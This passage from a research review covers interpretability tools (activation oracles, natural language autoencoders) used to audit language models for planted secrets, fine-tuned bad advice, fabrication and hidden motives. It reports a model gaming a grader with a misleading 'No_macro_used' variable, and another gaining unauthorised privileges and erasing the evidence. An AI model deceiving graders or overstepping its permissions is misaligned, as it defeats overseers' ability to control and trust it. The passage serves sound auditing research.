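A better experiment would separate the model's belief that it is being tested from how artificial the prompt looks. Researchers could give an artificial-looking prompt convincing evidence that the request is real, and a natural-looking prompt equally convincing evidence that it is a test. The score should depend on the evidence if it measures belief, and on the prompt's style if it measures artificiality. The evidence would have to avoid words such as "test", because the NLA might just repeat them.

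### Activation oracles on planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. They compared the oracles with earlier auditing agents, which had five tools for examining a model's internals and five that used only its inputs and outputs. Besides the secret word in the guessing game, they tested two other kinds of secret. One model followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified these instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method using internals. Other models had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it.

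The oracles beat the best method that uses the model's internals on all three kinds of secret, but they beat the best method without access to the model's internals on only two. This second method is very simple, since the auditor just begins the user's message with words such as "The secret is" and lets the model finish it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models to give bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. They gave the oracle the difference between the activations of each trained model and its original. An auditing agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. The oracles matched an earlier method that required about 100 trial runs to tune. Blasi Núñez and colleagues similarly used NLAs to describe the difference between a guessing-game model and its original, and the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. Further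 training on such differences improved the results, including for models held out of that training.

### Trying oracles on other safety tasks

*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which mainly concerns the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, reports much less success with the published oracles on other tasks. A judge model rated about half of the oracle's answers on 77 queries as vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. For example, when Qwen was working on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle described arranging the letters in "BANANA".

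Correct answers were also hard to interpret, because an oracle may answer by paraphrasing nearby text, which it learned to recover in training. To rule this out, the researchers gave Qwen either a complete problem, such as one stating the length and width of a swimming pool, or a version missing a necessary measurement. They looked for neutral phrases that Qwen might write for either version, such as "That means we only need to".

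Given activations from these phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. When nothing was missing, it reported missing information 59% of the time. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper with the same findings, reports results at or near chance on all three tasks where recovering nearby text could not help.

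Part of the problem may be that Qwen's activations don't encode the missing measurement while it writes such a phrase. The researchers also tested whether the oracle could tell if a user's stated preference had changed Qwen's answer. Given activations from the whole response, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers scored it on its own training examples, so that figure is probably too high.

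They also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to change course in the middle of an arithmetic problem. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific, but another model could work out about half of those from the preceding text. That left about 5%, or roughly 100 out of 2,300. Because vague answers are hard to reject, an auditor might not find one useful answer in twenty acceptable.

The oracles did better at detecting an intervention. When the researchers steered Qwen slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. But on subjects Qwen was trained to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The researchers suggest that the oracle's training had weakened the censorship, so its answers need not have come from the target's activations.

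### Motives in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes a system card describing the tests on each major model. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a case where a training task prohibited macros, a kind of automatic code substitution. The model used a macro anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" set to "True". The NLA's descriptions portrayed this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned such a trick in its output.

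*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* cites two further examples from system cards. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain unauthorised privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The descriptions portrayed the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. According to the Claude Opus 4.8 card, NLAs helped researchers find points in that model's training where it apparently reasoned about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

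The transcripts of Mythos Preview show the misleading variable and the removal of evidence, so an auditor could investigate both without an NLA. The descriptions add a motive, which is much harder to confirm. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also report using interpretability tools on questions without known answers, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the results. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to confirm a lead independently is least practical for hidden motives, where auditors need it most. Researchers know a model's hidden motive only when they planted it themselves.

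### Newer tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing developed tests that resemble audits but have answers that researchers can check. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and asked Qwen questions such as what a writer's native language was or when a book was written. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate when it read the text. An auditor with a stronger model than the target may therefore gain little from such descriptions. They could matter more for auditing the most capable models, because no stronger model is available to read the text.

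Another test used tasks that Qwen could not complete because information was missing. Bazzani and Mossing kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably invented the information without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen represented the information as fake. Descriptions of honest transcripts contained such phrases only about 1% of the time. The results varied too much between training runs to show which NLA was best.

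Training for longer did not always make an NLA more useful. All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying a book's period and for revealing how Qwen solved a maths problem. The score for detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stayed flat.

In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) ran a similar maths test on several open models, using about 900 competition problems that the models had to answer immediately. They looked for plausible methods and intermediate calculations in the descriptions at the last token before the answer. Their conclusion on whether NLAs can reveal this reasoning is "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

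Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training reduced false claims but made the descriptions vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward described an academic event involving Korean language or culture. The vaguer description gives an auditor less to investigate. Adding the reward only for a short final phase substantially improved accuracy with a much smaller increase in vagueness, though the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.
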